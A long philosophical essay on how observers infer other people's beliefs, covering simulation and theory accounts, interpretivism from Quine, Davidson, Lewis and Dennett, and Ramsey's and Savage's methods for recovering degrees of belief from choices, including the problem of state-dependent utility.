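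Saxe compares predicting other people's thoughts to predicting the path of a rubber ring that shoots off the end of a spiral waterslide. Many people wrongly expect the ring to keep curving through the air. Someone who used a scale model might place the ring carelessly, but his errors would fall on both sides of the right answer. People who all err in the same direction are probably applying a false theory of motion. Similarly, if we used our own minds as models of other people's, our mistakes about them should not follow a false theory of how people think.

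Some of our mistakes about other minds apparently come from applying a mistaken rule. In one experiment, a child and an adult see someone take a bead from a dish of red and green beads and hide it in a bag. Only the child knows that the bead is green. When asked what colour the adult thinks it is, most four-year-olds say red. A child who failed to set aside her own knowledge would say green, and one who simulated the adult properly would say that the adult doesn't know. Saxe thinks the children are applying a rule that ignorant people get things wrong.

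Adults make systematic mistakes too. Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich asked husbands and wives how responsible they were for good and bad events in their marriage. Each then predicted the other's answers. Most expected their spouse to claim more of the credit and less of the blame, but people claimed about as much blame as credit.

Simulationists usually reply that the observer's mind works well enough as a model, but he has given it the wrong inputs. Saxe answers that they must then explain why the inputs are wrong in just this way. Sometimes they can, as with Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, in which far more people than anyone had predicted went on giving what they thought were dangerous electric shocks. Someone imagining the experiment at home leaves out the man in the laboratory coat who keeps telling him to continue, so he expects to refuse. Even the beads may have a similar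 explanation. A child who tries to set aside the fact that the bead is green may go too far and imagine that it is *not* green, which leaves only red.

The married couples are harder to explain. If people who divided credit and blame evenly had used themselves as the model, they would have expected their spouses to do the same. They must have added an assumption that other people are self-serving, which is a piece of theory. In *Defending simulation theory against the argument from error*, Short and Riggs argue that simulation can account for both over-generous and over-cynical expectations. Saxe allows that a mixed account, in which a theory helps to choose the inputs, could explain both, but points out that it gives up the simplicity that made simulation attractive. Still, a mixed account fits these cases best.

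Whichever process is responsible, a systematic mistake in predicting actions leads to a systematic mistake in inferring beliefs. An observer might watch one of Milgram's participants press the highest-voltage switch. If she is sure no decent person would do this if he thought it dangerous, she will conclude that he believed the shocks were harmless. She has underestimated the pressure on him, just as the childless man underestimated how much the mother wanted to reach her son.

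### When the target's own report is wrong

Ickes's method treats what the target wrote about her thoughts as the correct answer. Hodges and colleagues say this is more or less unavoidable, since nobody else has access to her passing thoughts. But she may have forgotten some, kept the embarrassing ones to herself or made some up while watching the recording.

In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often do not know why they do things. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly preferred the pair on the far right, yet none of them mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that it could have influenced them. According to Saxe, Daryl Bem had claimed ten years earlier that people who explain their own actions often make the same errors as observers who have only read about those actions. Bem concluded that both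 groups relied on the same everyday theory of behaviour.

Critics objected that no single shopper could have discovered the effect of position, because it shows up only when someone compares the choices of many shoppers. In 1980 Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people report accurately on what they are attending to, or were a moment ago, and go wrong mainly when researchers ask them for causes. Nisbett and Wilson had already accepted that people know a good deal about what they are thinking and feeling, as opposed to what caused it. So a woman who says she took an umbrella because she thinks it will rain is probably right about what she thinks, but she may be wrong about why she took it, just as Davidson's poisoner could be wrong about which of his two motives moved him.

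Ickes's targets report what they were thinking, not why, usually within minutes and with a recording to remind them. Their reports are therefore a reasonable standard for judging accuracy, but errors in them could make the scores too low or too high. A perceiver gets no points for noticing irritation that the target won't admit to, but gets full marks for writing what anyone would be expected to think if the target couldn't remember and wrote the same thing.

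### Passing thoughts and purposeful acts

The low scores in these experiments are for guessing what someone was thinking at a particular moment, which is much harder than working out what she believes. As the woman in the hall picks up her umbrella, she may be thinking about the dentist. An observer who writes "she thinks it's going to rain" would then score nothing by Ickes's method, though he may be right about her belief. Her belief is easier to infer because far fewer beliefs would explain why she picks up the umbrella than there are thoughts she could be having as she does it.

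People often agree about the beliefs behind simple purposeful acts, including those of agents in animated scenes. *The neural evidence for simulation is weaker than I think you think it is* (Saxe, 2009) describes a man who stops at his gym early on a Monday morning, finds it closed and goes on to work. Nearly anyone who saw him try the door would say that he had expected the gym to be open. He had forgotten that it was a national holiday, but no observer could see this, and he felt nothing while he was forgetting. Observers could equally suppose that he had never heard of the holiday, or that he thought the gym stayed open on holidays. They are likely to agree most about the belief that directly explains the action, and less about the beliefs and lapses behind that belief.

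Observers who agree about what someone believes may still all be wrong. For example, they may see a man try the door of a gym, assume he wants to exercise, and infer that he believes the gym is open. But if he is a security guard checking that the building is locked, he already believed it was closed.

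## Interpretivism, on which belief is what the best interpretation ascribes

Interpretivists think that to have a belief just is to be correctly interpretable as having it. The observers who misread the security guard at the gym would correct themselves if they followed him down the street and saw him try the door of the bank. On the interpretivist view, if they reasoned well and knew everything he ever did and everything he would have done in other situations, they could not be wrong about his beliefs.

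Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, finds this view in the writings of Davidson and Dennett. Before attacking it, he states it roughly as follows:

*S* believes that *p* if and only if an ideal interpreter with the right information would attribute to *S* the belief that *p*.

The interpreter's information cannot include what *S* believes, or the claim would be trivial. Interpretivists hold that we can know this claim by thinking about what belief is, without experiments. Davidson wrote that what a fully informed interpreter could know about a speaker's meanings "is all there is to learn", and that the same goes for beliefs.

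If interpretivism is right, an ordinary observer can still be mistaken because she has seen too little or reasoned badly. The silent Muscovite's neighbour is wrong about him because she does not know what he would say if he had nothing to fear. But someone who did know such things could work out every fact about his opinion. If two interpretations are equally good given all the evidence, neither leaves out any fact about what the person believes.

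### Quine's rabbit

Interpretivists took much of this from Quine, who imagined a linguist translating the language of a village that no outsider has studied. A rabbit runs past and a villager says "gavagai". As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains, the linguist guesses that the sentence means "Lo, a rabbit", since that is what she would have said. Once she thinks she knows the villagers' words for "yes" and "no", she asks "Gavagai?" when other rabbits appear, and again when there is only an owl. The villager says yes to the rabbits and no to the owl. Quine called the range of stimulations that would prompt a speaker to accept or reject a sentence its stimulus meaning, and by this test "gavagai" and "Lo, a rabbit" have the same stimulus meaning.

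"Gavagai" could be translated as "Lo, an undetached rabbit part" as well as "Lo, a rabbit". Whenever a rabbit is in view, so is a part still attached to it, so a villager's yes or no to "Gavagai?" will never count against a rival linguist who prefers the first translation. The linguist could point to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. If the villager says yes, he seems to be talking about whole rabbits. But to ask the question, the linguist has to translate "is the same as", and her rival can translate the villagers' phrase as "is part of the same rabbit as", which fits the answer equally well. Quine thought that such adjustments would always be available, and that there was no fact about which linguist was right.

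Quine had a broader argument about whole theories. Two scientific theories may agree about everything anyone could observe and disagree about the rest. A linguist who has matched all the villagers' observation sentences with her own might therefore attribute either theory to them, along with the beliefs that go with it. Noam Chomsky objected that this is ordinary underdetermination. Physicists also choose between theories that fit their data, and they do not conclude that there is no fact about which theory is true. Quine answered that translation is worse off than physics, because both translations still fit even after we choose one theory of nature and take every physical fact as settled. Since he held that the physical facts settle everything there is to settle, he concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right.

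This conclusion follows only if the physical facts that bear on meaning are facts about what people do in response to stimulation. Someone who thinks beliefs are brain states will want to look for relevant facts in the brain before accepting it. Critics such as John Searle also pointed out that the argument applies to one's own language. If it works, there is no fact about whether Quine himself meant rabbits when he said "rabbit", yet he presumably thought he knew what he meant. Quine still thought translation was possible in practice. He thought the linguist should write "rabbit" in her dictionary and that empathy would lead her to do so.

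### Davidson's radical interpreter

Davidson gave Quine's linguist a harder task, which he called radical interpretation. She has to find out what the speaker believes as well as what his words mean. He holds a sentence true partly because of what it means and partly because of what he believes, so his holding it true is, as Davidson put it in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), "the vector of two forces". This is Bennett's single equation with two unknowns again, with meaning in place of desire. According to Ellis, in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, Davidson took his solution from the philosopher Frank Ramsey's work on decisions, which was to hold one unknown fixed while solving for the other. If the speaker is German and the interpreter knows no German, she proceeds like this:

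1. She records which sentences he holds true, and when. He holds "Es regnet" true when it is raining near him, and seldom otherwise. Davidson assumed that she can recognise this attitude before she knows what any sentence means.
2. She assumes that his beliefs are mostly coherent. If he never accepts a sentence together with the same sentence plus "nicht", she can guess that "nicht" means "not".
3. She assumes that he is mostly right, by her own lights, about what is going on around him. This fixes his beliefs for the time being and lets her solve for meaning: "Es regnet" is true, when he says it, if and only if it is raining nearby.
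4. She breaks sentences into words and checks each word in other sentences. "Schnee ist weiss" is true and so is "grass is green", so truth alone would allow her to pair them. But he says "Schnee" while pointing at snow.
5. She revises. One dry morning he says "Es regnet" while a garden sprinkler is wetting the window. She could decide that the words also cover sprinklers, but it is simpler to suppose that he has made a mistake. She then checks whether her other translations still work.

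In this procedure, the interpreter hardly needs to refer to the speaker's beliefs until the last step. As long as he holds true only what she thinks true, she can match his sentences to the world and ignore his state of mind. She needs to mention his beliefs when he gets something wrong, which is why Davidson said that error "is what gives belief its point".

Davidson thought the interpreter had to be charitable. Without charity she could not take the third step, because she would not know which beliefs lay behind the sentences. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, he held that if she fails to find enough consistency in someone's behaviour, there is nothing to interpret.

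This is a convincing account of where a linguist has to start, but it is less clear why it should tell us what beliefs are. A detective has to assume that the burglar left traces, or she could not begin, but a burglar who left none could still have broken in. Ellis argues that Davidson did not fill this gap. Davidson seems to have started from the conviction that beliefs are open to interpretation, and his remarks about interpreters depend on it. He once claimed that all understanding of other people's speech involves radical interpretation, which would be a reason to think it important, but Ellis reports that he later abandoned this claim.

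### The handsome yawl

Davidson illustrates the method with a remark about a boat. A ketch sails by and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Both kinds of boat have a tall mast with a shorter one behind it, but on a yawl the shorter mast stands further back, behind the rudder post. Your companion may have misjudged where the shorter mast is, or he may see it correctly and use "yawl" for what other people call a ketch. Davidson thought the second explanation more likely if the companion's eyesight is good and nothing blocks his view.

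| | Odd belief | Odd word |
|---|---|---|
| What he means by "yawl" | A yawl | A ketch |
| Where he thinks the short mast is | Behind the rudder post | In front of the rudder post |
| If you hand him binoculars | He corrects himself | He says it again |
| If you ask him to draw a yawl | He draws a yawl | He draws a ketch |

Either reading explains his remark, because a change in what we take him to mean can make up for a change in what we take him to believe. We can usually decide between them by giving him binoculars or asking him to draw a yawl, but both tests depend on further assumptions about him. If he says "yawl" again after using the binoculars, he may be too proud to admit a mistake. If he draws a ketch, he may be bad at drawing. We could defend the odd belief indefinitely with such excuses, but the principle of charity counts against crediting him with more and more peculiarities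 to save one reading of one word.

Davidson thought that in other cases nothing in the world decides between two readings, provided we keep to one and adjust the rest of our interpretation to suit. Suppose a woman says "blue" of emeralds and of other things most people call green. We can say that she means green by "blue" and is right about emeralds, or that she means blue and is wrong about them. But if she also says "blue" of grass, limes and unripe bananas, and sorts them all with emeralds, the second reading gives her a false belief about almost every green thing she has ever seen. Davidson's own principle of charity seems to count heavily against that reading, so the two seem less evenly matched than he suggests.

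### Charity, humanity and Lewis's Karl

The name "principle of charity" comes from Neil Wilson, who used it in 1959. Jackman (2003), in *Charity, Self Interpretation, and Belief*, distinguishes Wilson's principle from both Quine's and Davidson's. If the principle told us only to make people right as often as possible, it would be a bad guide. Richard Grandy showed this in 1973 with an example in which Paul has just arrived at a party and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." The man Paul can see is not a philosopher, and his martini glass contains water. In the garden, where Paul has not been, a philosopher is drinking the only martini at the party. Taking Paul's belief to be about the man in the garden would make it true, but nobody would interpret him that way, because he has no way of knowing that this man exists.

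Grandy proposed a principle of humanity instead. The interpreter should attribute beliefs and desires to Paul so that his mind is connected to his surroundings in ways as similar as possible to how hers is connected to her own. In Paul's place she would have been wrong about the glass, so she should take him to be wrong about it too. The same applies to the villager who takes a wooden decoy for a rabbit. Davidson's principle of charity is closer to Grandy's principle than its name suggests, because he told the interpreter to allow for "explicable error", and Paul's error is easy to explain.

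Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, stated the idea more exactly. He imagined that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, down to the charge of each particle in him, and want to know what he believes, desires and means. A crude principle of charity would give Karl our own beliefs. Lewis's improved version requires that there be some method of learning from evidence, *I*, such that

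*I*(our evidence) ≈ our beliefs, and *I*(Karl's evidence) ≈ Karl's beliefs.

Karl may then be wrong wherever his evidence would have misled us. Similarly, some common set of basic values must yield roughly our desires when combined with our beliefs, and roughly Karl's desires when combined with his. The match is only rough because upbringing also affects desires, and Karl may, for example, have learned to like raw eel.

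Lewis added five more constraints:

- *Rationalization.* Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Ideally, nothing else he could have done had a higher expected utility.
- *Truthfulness.* He should want not to say the equivalent of "Lion!" unless a lion is there, and should expect the same of the people he talks to.
- *Generativity.* The meanings of his sentences should follow from a finite and fairly simple set of rules.
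- *Manifestation.* What he is disposed to say should normally express what he believes, unless he has a reason to deceive.
- *Triangle.* His beliefs and desires should be the same whether we state them in his language or in ours.

Lewis thought that Davidson relied too much on language because he used only charity, generativity and the triangle principle. Lewis preferred to start with everything that Karl, the person being interpreted, does, including his speech, and to work out his beliefs and desires before asking what his words mean. This order seems better. For example, a man who applauds Stalin at every meeting is not holding a sentence true by applauding, and we cannot tell what he thinks of Stalin without considering his desire to stay alive.

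Lewis said, however, that he was asking how the physical facts about Karl determine what Karl believes, not how anyone could find out, and that the all-knowing interpreter only dramatised the question. Byrne therefore denies that Lewis was an interpretivist. An interpretivist, as Byrne uses the term, holds that the interpreter's verdict is part of what belief is, but Lewis's account would lose nothing without the interpreter.

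### Dennett and the charge of fiction

Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting behaviour. We take the physical stance when we use the laws of physics to predict what a pot of water will do on a stove, and the design stance when we predict what an alarm clock will do from what its makers designed it for. Neither is much use against a chess computer, whose workings are too complicated to follow. It is easier to treat the computer as a rational opponent. We work out what it ought to believe, given the position on the board, and what it ought to want, which is to win, and we expect it to make the move that these would justify. This is the intentional stance, and we take it towards one another all the time. In 1979 Dennett claimed that to be a true believer is just to be a system whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts.

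That makes beliefs sound like a convenient fiction. Robert Nozick objected that beings who could calculate the path of every particle would not need to ascribe beliefs. *Dennett y el realismo fisicista* recounts Dennett's reply that such beings would miss something real. Suppose a woman picks up the telephone, says she is glad her husband is coming home early and bringing his boss to dinner, and asks him to buy some wine. Anyone who hears this can predict that two people will soon get out of a car with a bottle. A Martian could make the same prediction by calculating the motions of countless particles. But he would not understand how a human did it so quickly, or see that the two men would still have arrived with a bottle if they had taken another road or another car.

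Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, treated beliefs and desires as patterns in what people do, visible through a good deal of noise. On his account, a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data than listing every item. For example, a frame might have ten rows of ninety dots, with each row alternating ten black dots and ten white ones, starting with black, so that the frame shows five black bars. Sending the frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. If a faulty printer gets nine of the dots wrong, we can send the rule for the bars and a list of the nine exceptions. Ten bits are enough to locate each exception, so the list takes 90 bits, and the whole message is still much shorter than 900 bits. The bars are therefore a real pattern even in the faulty frame. If the printer instead chose every dot at random, there would be no bars, and mentioning them would not shorten the message.

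Dennett also compared beliefs to centres of gravity. No one could find a boat's centre of gravity by taking the boat apart, but its position explains why the boat capsizes. Other points could be defined in the same way but are useless, such as his "lost sock center", the middle of the smallest sphere that would contain every sock he had ever lost.

This is a good answer to the charge that beliefs are fictions, but it does not show that beliefs cause anything, at least in the way Davidson thought. If only one of the poisoner's two desires moved him, a pattern in his actual behaviour may not show which. Dennett can point to what the man would have done without one of the desires, but then the pattern has to include things that never happened.

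### What each of them leaves undecided

All four philosophers accept some indeterminacy, but they disagree about where it arises and what it means.

| | What may stay open after all the evidence | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Quine | What words refer to, and how to translate whole sentences | There is no fact about which translation is right |
| Davidson | What words refer to, and some trades between belief and meaning | Rival interpretations describe the same facts on different scales |
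| Lewis | How sentences break into meaningful parts, and which compromise is best when no attribution fits every constraint | Some looseness, but no perfect ties between different sets of beliefs |
| Dennett | Sometimes, which beliefs a person has | No deeper fact breaks the tie |

Davidson compared rival interpretations to temperature scales, since it makes no difference whether we say that water freezes at 32 degrees Fahrenheit or at 0 degrees Celsius. The comparison works well for reference. We could take "Rome" to refer to the area a hundred miles south of Rome, and "is a city in Italy" to be true of areas a hundred miles south of Italian cities. "Rome is a city in Italy" would still be true, and we would expect the same behaviour from anyone who said it. The comparison works much less well for the woman who says that emeralds are blue. On one reading she is mistaken about emeralds and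 on the other she is not, whereas two thermometers that differed in that way would not both be right.

Dennett allowed ties of this more serious kind, in which two interpreters do equally well with different accounts of a friend's beliefs. He compared them to two people who see different patterns in the same noisy frame of dots. One pattern might be simple with many exceptions and the other complicated with few, and both people might win money by betting on the dots. He thought such ties were important in theory but negligible in practice.

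Lewis said that if anyone proved to him that two different sets of beliefs could both satisfy all the constraints, he would conclude that we had not yet found all the constraints. He had drawn his constraints from common sense and admitted that he might have overlooked some, so it was not unreasonable to look for another before giving up, even if this sounds like a way to avoid ever losing the argument. He needed all of his constraints, since decision theorists have proved that choices alone can fit more than one combination of beliefs and desires.

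In practice Quine's indeterminacy hardly matters. A jury deciding whether the defendant believed the gun was loaded does not care whether he was thinking of guns or of undetached gun parts, because his actions and the verdict would be the same either way. The compromises Lewis mentioned are more common and more troublesome. His example was a compulsive thief, whose desires may be so confused that no account of them fits everything he does.

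### A lookup table, a puppet and a faulty calculator

If belief depends only on how someone behaves and would behave, what produces the behaviour should not matter. In 1981 Ned Block described a machine meant to show that it does. Programmers list every sensible typed conversation that could take place in an hour. Whenever someone types a sentence, the machine looks for a listed conversation that starts with everything typed so far, and prints the next line. Block said the machine had the intelligence of a toaster. It could talk about the weather or its childhood as well as a person can, but it works nothing out.

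Nobody could build Block's machine. If a conversation has twenty turns, and the person could type any of a million sentences at each one, the machine's list would have to cover 10¹²⁰ possibilities. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Dennett relied on this sort of combinatorial explosion in his reply to Block, and it shows that we will never mistake such a machine for a person. But interpretivists say their view follows from what belief is, so even a machine too large to exist can be a counterexample to it.

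They can also let the interpreter look inside the subject. Byrne points out that interpretivism allows this, as long as she is not told what the subject believes. She would find the list and withdraw her attributions of belief. I suspect most people would want her to, but this reply makes a large concession, that two things can behave in exactly the same way and only one of them have beliefs.

Christopher Peacocke's 1983 example uses a human body instead of a keyboard. The body's brain has been removed, and a computer on Mars controls it by radio. The computer stores a vast but finite list of what a typical human being would do given any past history and present stimulation, so the body behaves just as a person would. Peacocke thought that it had no beliefs and was only a Martian marionette. Byrne finds this debatable. He suggests shrinking the computer to the size of a brain and putting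 it inside the skull, which should make no difference to whether the body has beliefs, and he thinks the story then loses much of its force. The computer still uses a stored list, as Block's machine does, so Peacocke's case adds little to Block's beyond the distance between computer and body.

People who are persistently irrational raise the opposite problem, because they seem to have beliefs that a charitable interpreter would not give them. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983, people read about Linda, a former student activist. Most of them thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This cannot be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A charitable interpreter might suppose that they took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was not a feminist. But when the researchers changed the wording to "a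 bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", more than half still made the mistake. Davidson can accept this, because the mistake is easy to explain, given that Linda sounds like a feminist, and because the people who made it had plenty of sensible beliefs about banks.

It is harder to know what an interpretivist should say about someone who makes sense hardly anywhere. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, compared such a person to a faulty pocket calculator. In a certain model, one state of the circuits counts as having the number 6099241494 in register 17 because of what that state usually does in those calculators. Even if the state does something else in a defective one, we would still say that the number is in the register. Likewise, Karl might believe that he is a fool because he is in the state that plays the part of that belief in most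 people, even if it plays a different part in him. On this view a very irrational man can have beliefs, but an interpreter who studied only Karl's behaviour, however thoroughly, would not discover this one. She would also have to know about his inner states and about other people.

### The priest and the deacon

Even where someone behaves normally, interpreters may disagree because they want different things from an interpretation. Curry (2020), in *Interpretivism and norms*, describes a Catholic parishioner who goes to mass every Sunday, recites the creed and never misses a parish barbecue, but says at Bible study that she is "not so sure about the whole Easter thing". Her deacon and her priest agree about everything she does, thinks and feels. The deacon concludes that she does not believe in the resurrection, but the priest concludes that she does, because he thinks that taking part in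 the life of the Church is the surest sign of belief.

Davidson would choose the interpretation that makes the parishioner most intelligible, and Dennett the one that best predicts what she will do. Bruno Mölder would ask what ordinary members of her community would say. Curry thinks none of these standards is privileged. He cites evidence that people in different cultures learn to think about beliefs differently, and that people attribute beliefs to judge or influence one another as well as to understand and predict. He concludes that the parishioner believes in the resurrection relative to the priest's idea of that belief, but not relative to the deacon's. Similarly, a raspberry may be a dull red to a human and a brighter colour to a black bear, without either seeing it wrongly. An attribution can still be false, since the priest would be mistaken if the parishioner only pretended to pray.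 Curry also expects serious disagreements to be rare, because people learn from one another what to count as believing something.

The evidence shows that people use different standards, but not that every standard is equally good. Byrne's interpretivist can also reply that if ordinary practice, applied without mistakes, gives one answer about the parishioner, then either the priest or the deacon is wrong. If it gives no answer, the ideal interpreter should report that it is indeterminate whether she believes, and both men are wrong to be so definite. The indeterminate verdict describes her better than Curry's conclusion does. Most people would say that she half believes, and Curry allows that the two men might agree that her attitude is sceptical but reverent.

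Realists about inner representation, such as Jerry Fodor, reject the question of whose standard to use. They hold that to believe something is to have a stored mental representation of it that helps control what one infers and does. On their view, the parishioner might be 55 per cent confident of the resurrection, or she might have one representation that guides her in church and a conflicting one that guides her at Bible study, but which of these is true does not depend on whether the priest or the deacon is interpreting her.

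One of Byrne's objections to interpretivism helps the realists. Suppose you are walking alone through a forest and glimpse a rabbit in some tall grass. Rabbits are familiar to you, so you do not slow down or turn your head, and by the end of the walk you have forgotten it. For a moment you believed that there was a rabbit ahead, but someone who had filmed every movement you ever made would find no sign of that belief. An interpretivist can reply that you would have mentioned the rabbit if you had met a hunter. Byrne accepts that this is relevant but objects that nobody could learn it by watching you, so an interpreter who knows it is no longer an idealised version of the linguist in the village or of a person guessing what a friend thinks.

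A realist can say that the sight of the rabbit left a trace in your memory for a few minutes. He then has to explain why that trace was a belief about a rabbit and not merely a change in your brain, and he will probably mention the hunter too. Realists therefore need facts about what people would do almost as much as interpretivists do. The two sides disagree over whether those facts are evidence of the belief or all there is to the belief. An observer walking behind you would have had access to neither the memory trace nor the conversation with the hunter, so she would have missed a belief that you had.

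## Recovering degrees of belief from choices

An interpreter can conclude that the woman with the umbrella believes it will rain without saying how confident she is. Decision theorists try to measure that confidence. They express a degree of belief as a number *p* between 0 (certain that something won't happen) and 1 (certain that it will). They express how much an agent values an outcome as another number, called its utility.

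Suppose that carrying the umbrella costs her *c*, whatever the weather, and that getting wet would cost her *L*. If she leaves the umbrella at home, her expected loss is *pL*, the loss multiplied by how likely she thinks it is. She does better to take it when *pL* is greater than *c*, that is, when

*p* > *c*/*L*.

If *c* is 1 and *L* is 5, an observer who sees her take it can conclude that she thinks rain more than 20 per cent likely. If she hates getting wet so much that *L* is 50, he can conclude only that she thinks rain more than 2 per cent likely. Her choice puts a lower limit on *p*, and the limit depends on *L*, which he cannot see.

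More choices of the same kind don't remove the difficulty. The observer could offer her more and more money to leave the umbrella behind, and note the amount at which she accepts. He would then know *pL* but not *p*. Someone who thinks rain 10 per cent likely and would lose 20 by getting wet accepts at the same amount as someone who thinks it 40 per cent likely and would lose 5.

### Ramsey's coin

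Frank Ramsey found a way to measure desires first, in an essay of 1926 called "Truth and Probability". Bradley, in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, considers it a solution to the problem of measuring partial belief that in many ways nobody has surpassed. An observer could apply it to the woman like this:

1. He finds a proposition whose truth doesn't matter to her in itself, such as that a coin will land heads. Ramsey called such propositions ethically neutral.
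2. He checks that she believes it to degree one half. She prefers a concert ticket to a pen. He offers her the ticket if the coin lands heads and the pen if it lands tails, or the other way round. If she doesn't mind which, she thinks heads and tails equally likely.
3. He uses the coin to scale her utilities. He calls the ticket 100 and the pen 0, which is as arbitrary as the choice of a zero and a degree for a thermometer. If she values a book exactly as much as a toss of the coin for the ticket or the pen, the book is worth 50. If she values a scarf as much as a toss for the book or the pen, the scarf is worth 25.
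4. He reads off her other degrees of belief. If she would as soon have the scarf as a gamble that gives her the ticket if it rains and the pen if it doesn't, she thinks rain 25 per cent likely.

The second step works because of a short piece of algebra, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* also sets out. Let *h* be her degree of belief in heads, and *T* and *P* the utilities of the ticket and the pen. If the two gambles are worth the same to her, then

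*hT* + (1 − *h*)*P* = *hP* + (1 − *h*)*T*,

which simplifies to (2*h* − 1)(*T* − *P*) = 0. She prefers the ticket, so *T* − *P* is not zero, and *h* must be one half.

Some philosophers doubt that there are any ethically neutral propositions, and Elliott, in *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, gives a theorem that doesn't rely on them. In practice a coin seems neutral enough, unless she has a superstition about heads. The last step is more worrying, because the ticket's value to her may depend on whether it rains. If the concert is outdoors, the ticket may be worth only 50 to her when it rains. She would then have to think rain 50 per cent likely, not 25, to value the gamble as much as the scarf.

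### Savage's theorem

Ramsey only sketched a proof that his method would work. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage gave a full proof for a method of his own. He listed conditions on preferences and showed that anyone whose preferences meet them chooses as if she had utilities and degrees of belief and preferred actions with higher expected utility. In his framework, only one set of degrees of belief fits her preferences, and only one set of utilities does, apart from the choice of zero and unit.

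Savage's observer starts by comparing bets, so he doesn't need a coin. If the woman prefers a bet that pays £10 for rain to one that pays £10 for a goalless draw, she presumably thinks rain is more likely. To get a number, he can compare rain with drawing a ball from an urn of balls numbered 1 to 100. If she would rather bet on rain than on a ball numbered 1 to 29, but would rather bet on a ball numbered 1 to 31 than on rain, she thinks rain is about 30 per cent likely.

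Two of Savage's conditions make these comparisons possible. The third requires that if she prefers one prize to another, she still prefers it supposing that it rains, or that any other event she hasn't ruled out occurs. The fourth requires that changing the size of the prize doesn't change which event she would rather bet on. Neither condition guarantees that a prize is worth as much to her when it rains as when it's sunny.

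### The same choices from different beliefs

Let *p*(*s*) be her degree of belief that the world is in state *s* (rainy or dry, for example), and *u*(*a*, *s*) the utility for her of doing *a* in that state. The expected utility of *a* is

EU(*a*) = Σ *p*(*s*) *u*(*a*, *s*),

with one term for each state. Now take any other probabilities *q*(*s*), none of them zero, and replace each utility by *v*(*a*, *s*) = *u*(*a*, *s*) *p*(*s*)/*q*(*s*). Then

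Σ *q*(*s*) *v*(*a*, *s*) = Σ *q*(*s*) *u*(*a*, *s*) *p*(*s*)/*q*(*s*) = Σ *p*(*s*) *u*(*a*, *s*).

Each *q*(*s*) cancels, so every action has exactly the expected utility it had before. Here is the umbrella worked out for a woman who thinks rain 30 per cent likely and one who thinks it 60 per cent likely:

| | If it rains | If it stays dry | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Degree of belief** | **0.3** | **0.7** | |
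| Umbrella | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| No umbrella | −5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| **Degree of belief** | **0.6** | **0.4** | |
| Umbrella | −0.5 | −1.75 | −1 |
| No umbrella | −2.5 | 0 | −1.5 |

Both women take the umbrella. They would also agree about a raincoat, a taxi or a bet on the weather if their utilities for these differed in the same proportions, so no further choice of this kind can distinguish them. The woman who thinks rain is 60 per cent likely has ordinary preferences. She minds a soaking less than the other woman does, and she minds carrying an umbrella more on a dry day than on a wet one, perhaps because she feels silly with it in the sun.

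The observer can rule her out only by assuming that utilities don't depend on the state, so that carrying an umbrella, or winning £10, is worth the same whatever the weather. When this assumption fails, economists speak of state-dependent utility. The assumption is probably close to the truth for small bets on the weather, but the observer cannot learn that from her choices.

It fails badly in an example that the economist Robert Aumann put to Savage in a letter, and that Baccelli (2015) develops in detail in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*. Mrs Smith needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Her husband is a surgeon, and she wants his expert opinion of her chances, so she asks a decision theorist to infer it from the bets he is willing to make. Suppose Mr Smith thinks her chances are even. If grief at her death would halve his enjoyment of money, he would bet as if he thought she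 had only one chance in three of dying. If grief would make money worthless to him, he would bet as if he were certain she would live. In both cases he meets all of Savage's conditions, so the theorist could not detect the error from his bets.

Sometimes the theorist can tell from the choices that something is wrong. Suppose that widowhood would instead make Mr Smith cautious, so that $*x* would have a utility of √*x* for him if she died and *x* if she lived. Suppose also that he thinks her death 50 per cent likely, and another event, which can happen only if she lives, 10 per cent likely. With $100 at stake, he would rather bet on the other event, since 0.1 × 100 is more than 0.5 × 10. With $9 at stake, he would rather bet on her death, since 0.5 × 3 is more than 0.1 × 9. His preference between the bets changes with the stake, which violates Savage's fourth condition.

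*A Separation of Utility and Beliefs Through Betting Consistency* describes one such check, which tests whether the prize halfway in value between two others is the same for bets on different events. The check should detect the cautious Mr Smith but not the downhearted one, because halving all his utilities does not change which prize is halfway.

### Attempts to close the gap

Savage replied to Aumann that such examples misdescribe the outcomes. Winning $50 and losing one's wife is a different outcome from winning $50 and keeping her, and each can have its own utility. That is surely right about Mr Smith, but Savage's method then requires him to rank options that could not exist, such as one that gives him "$50 and the operation has succeeded" even if the operation fails. Baccelli thinks Ramsey's method does not solve the problem either.

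Jacques Drèze looked for the missing information in people's power to influence events. An archer who will receive $100 for missing a target has a reason to miss it on purpose, and how people use such opportunities can show how much they care about each result. In *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, Baccelli (2019) rejects a common view among decision theorists that the problem can be solved only for agents with some influence of this kind. Drèze's approach would not help Mrs Smith, because her husband cannot affect the operation.

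Edi Karni and David Schmeidler proposed measuring the utilities separately. They would ask Mr Smith to rank imaginary lotteries that specify his wife's chances of survival, for example a 50 per cent chance that she lives and he has $50, and a 50 per cent chance that she dies and he has $100. Since the probabilities are given, his ranking depends only on his utilities. The theorist can then divide the utilities out of his preferences among real bets, which leaves his degrees of belief. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2016), in *State-dependent utilities*, prove a similar theorem.

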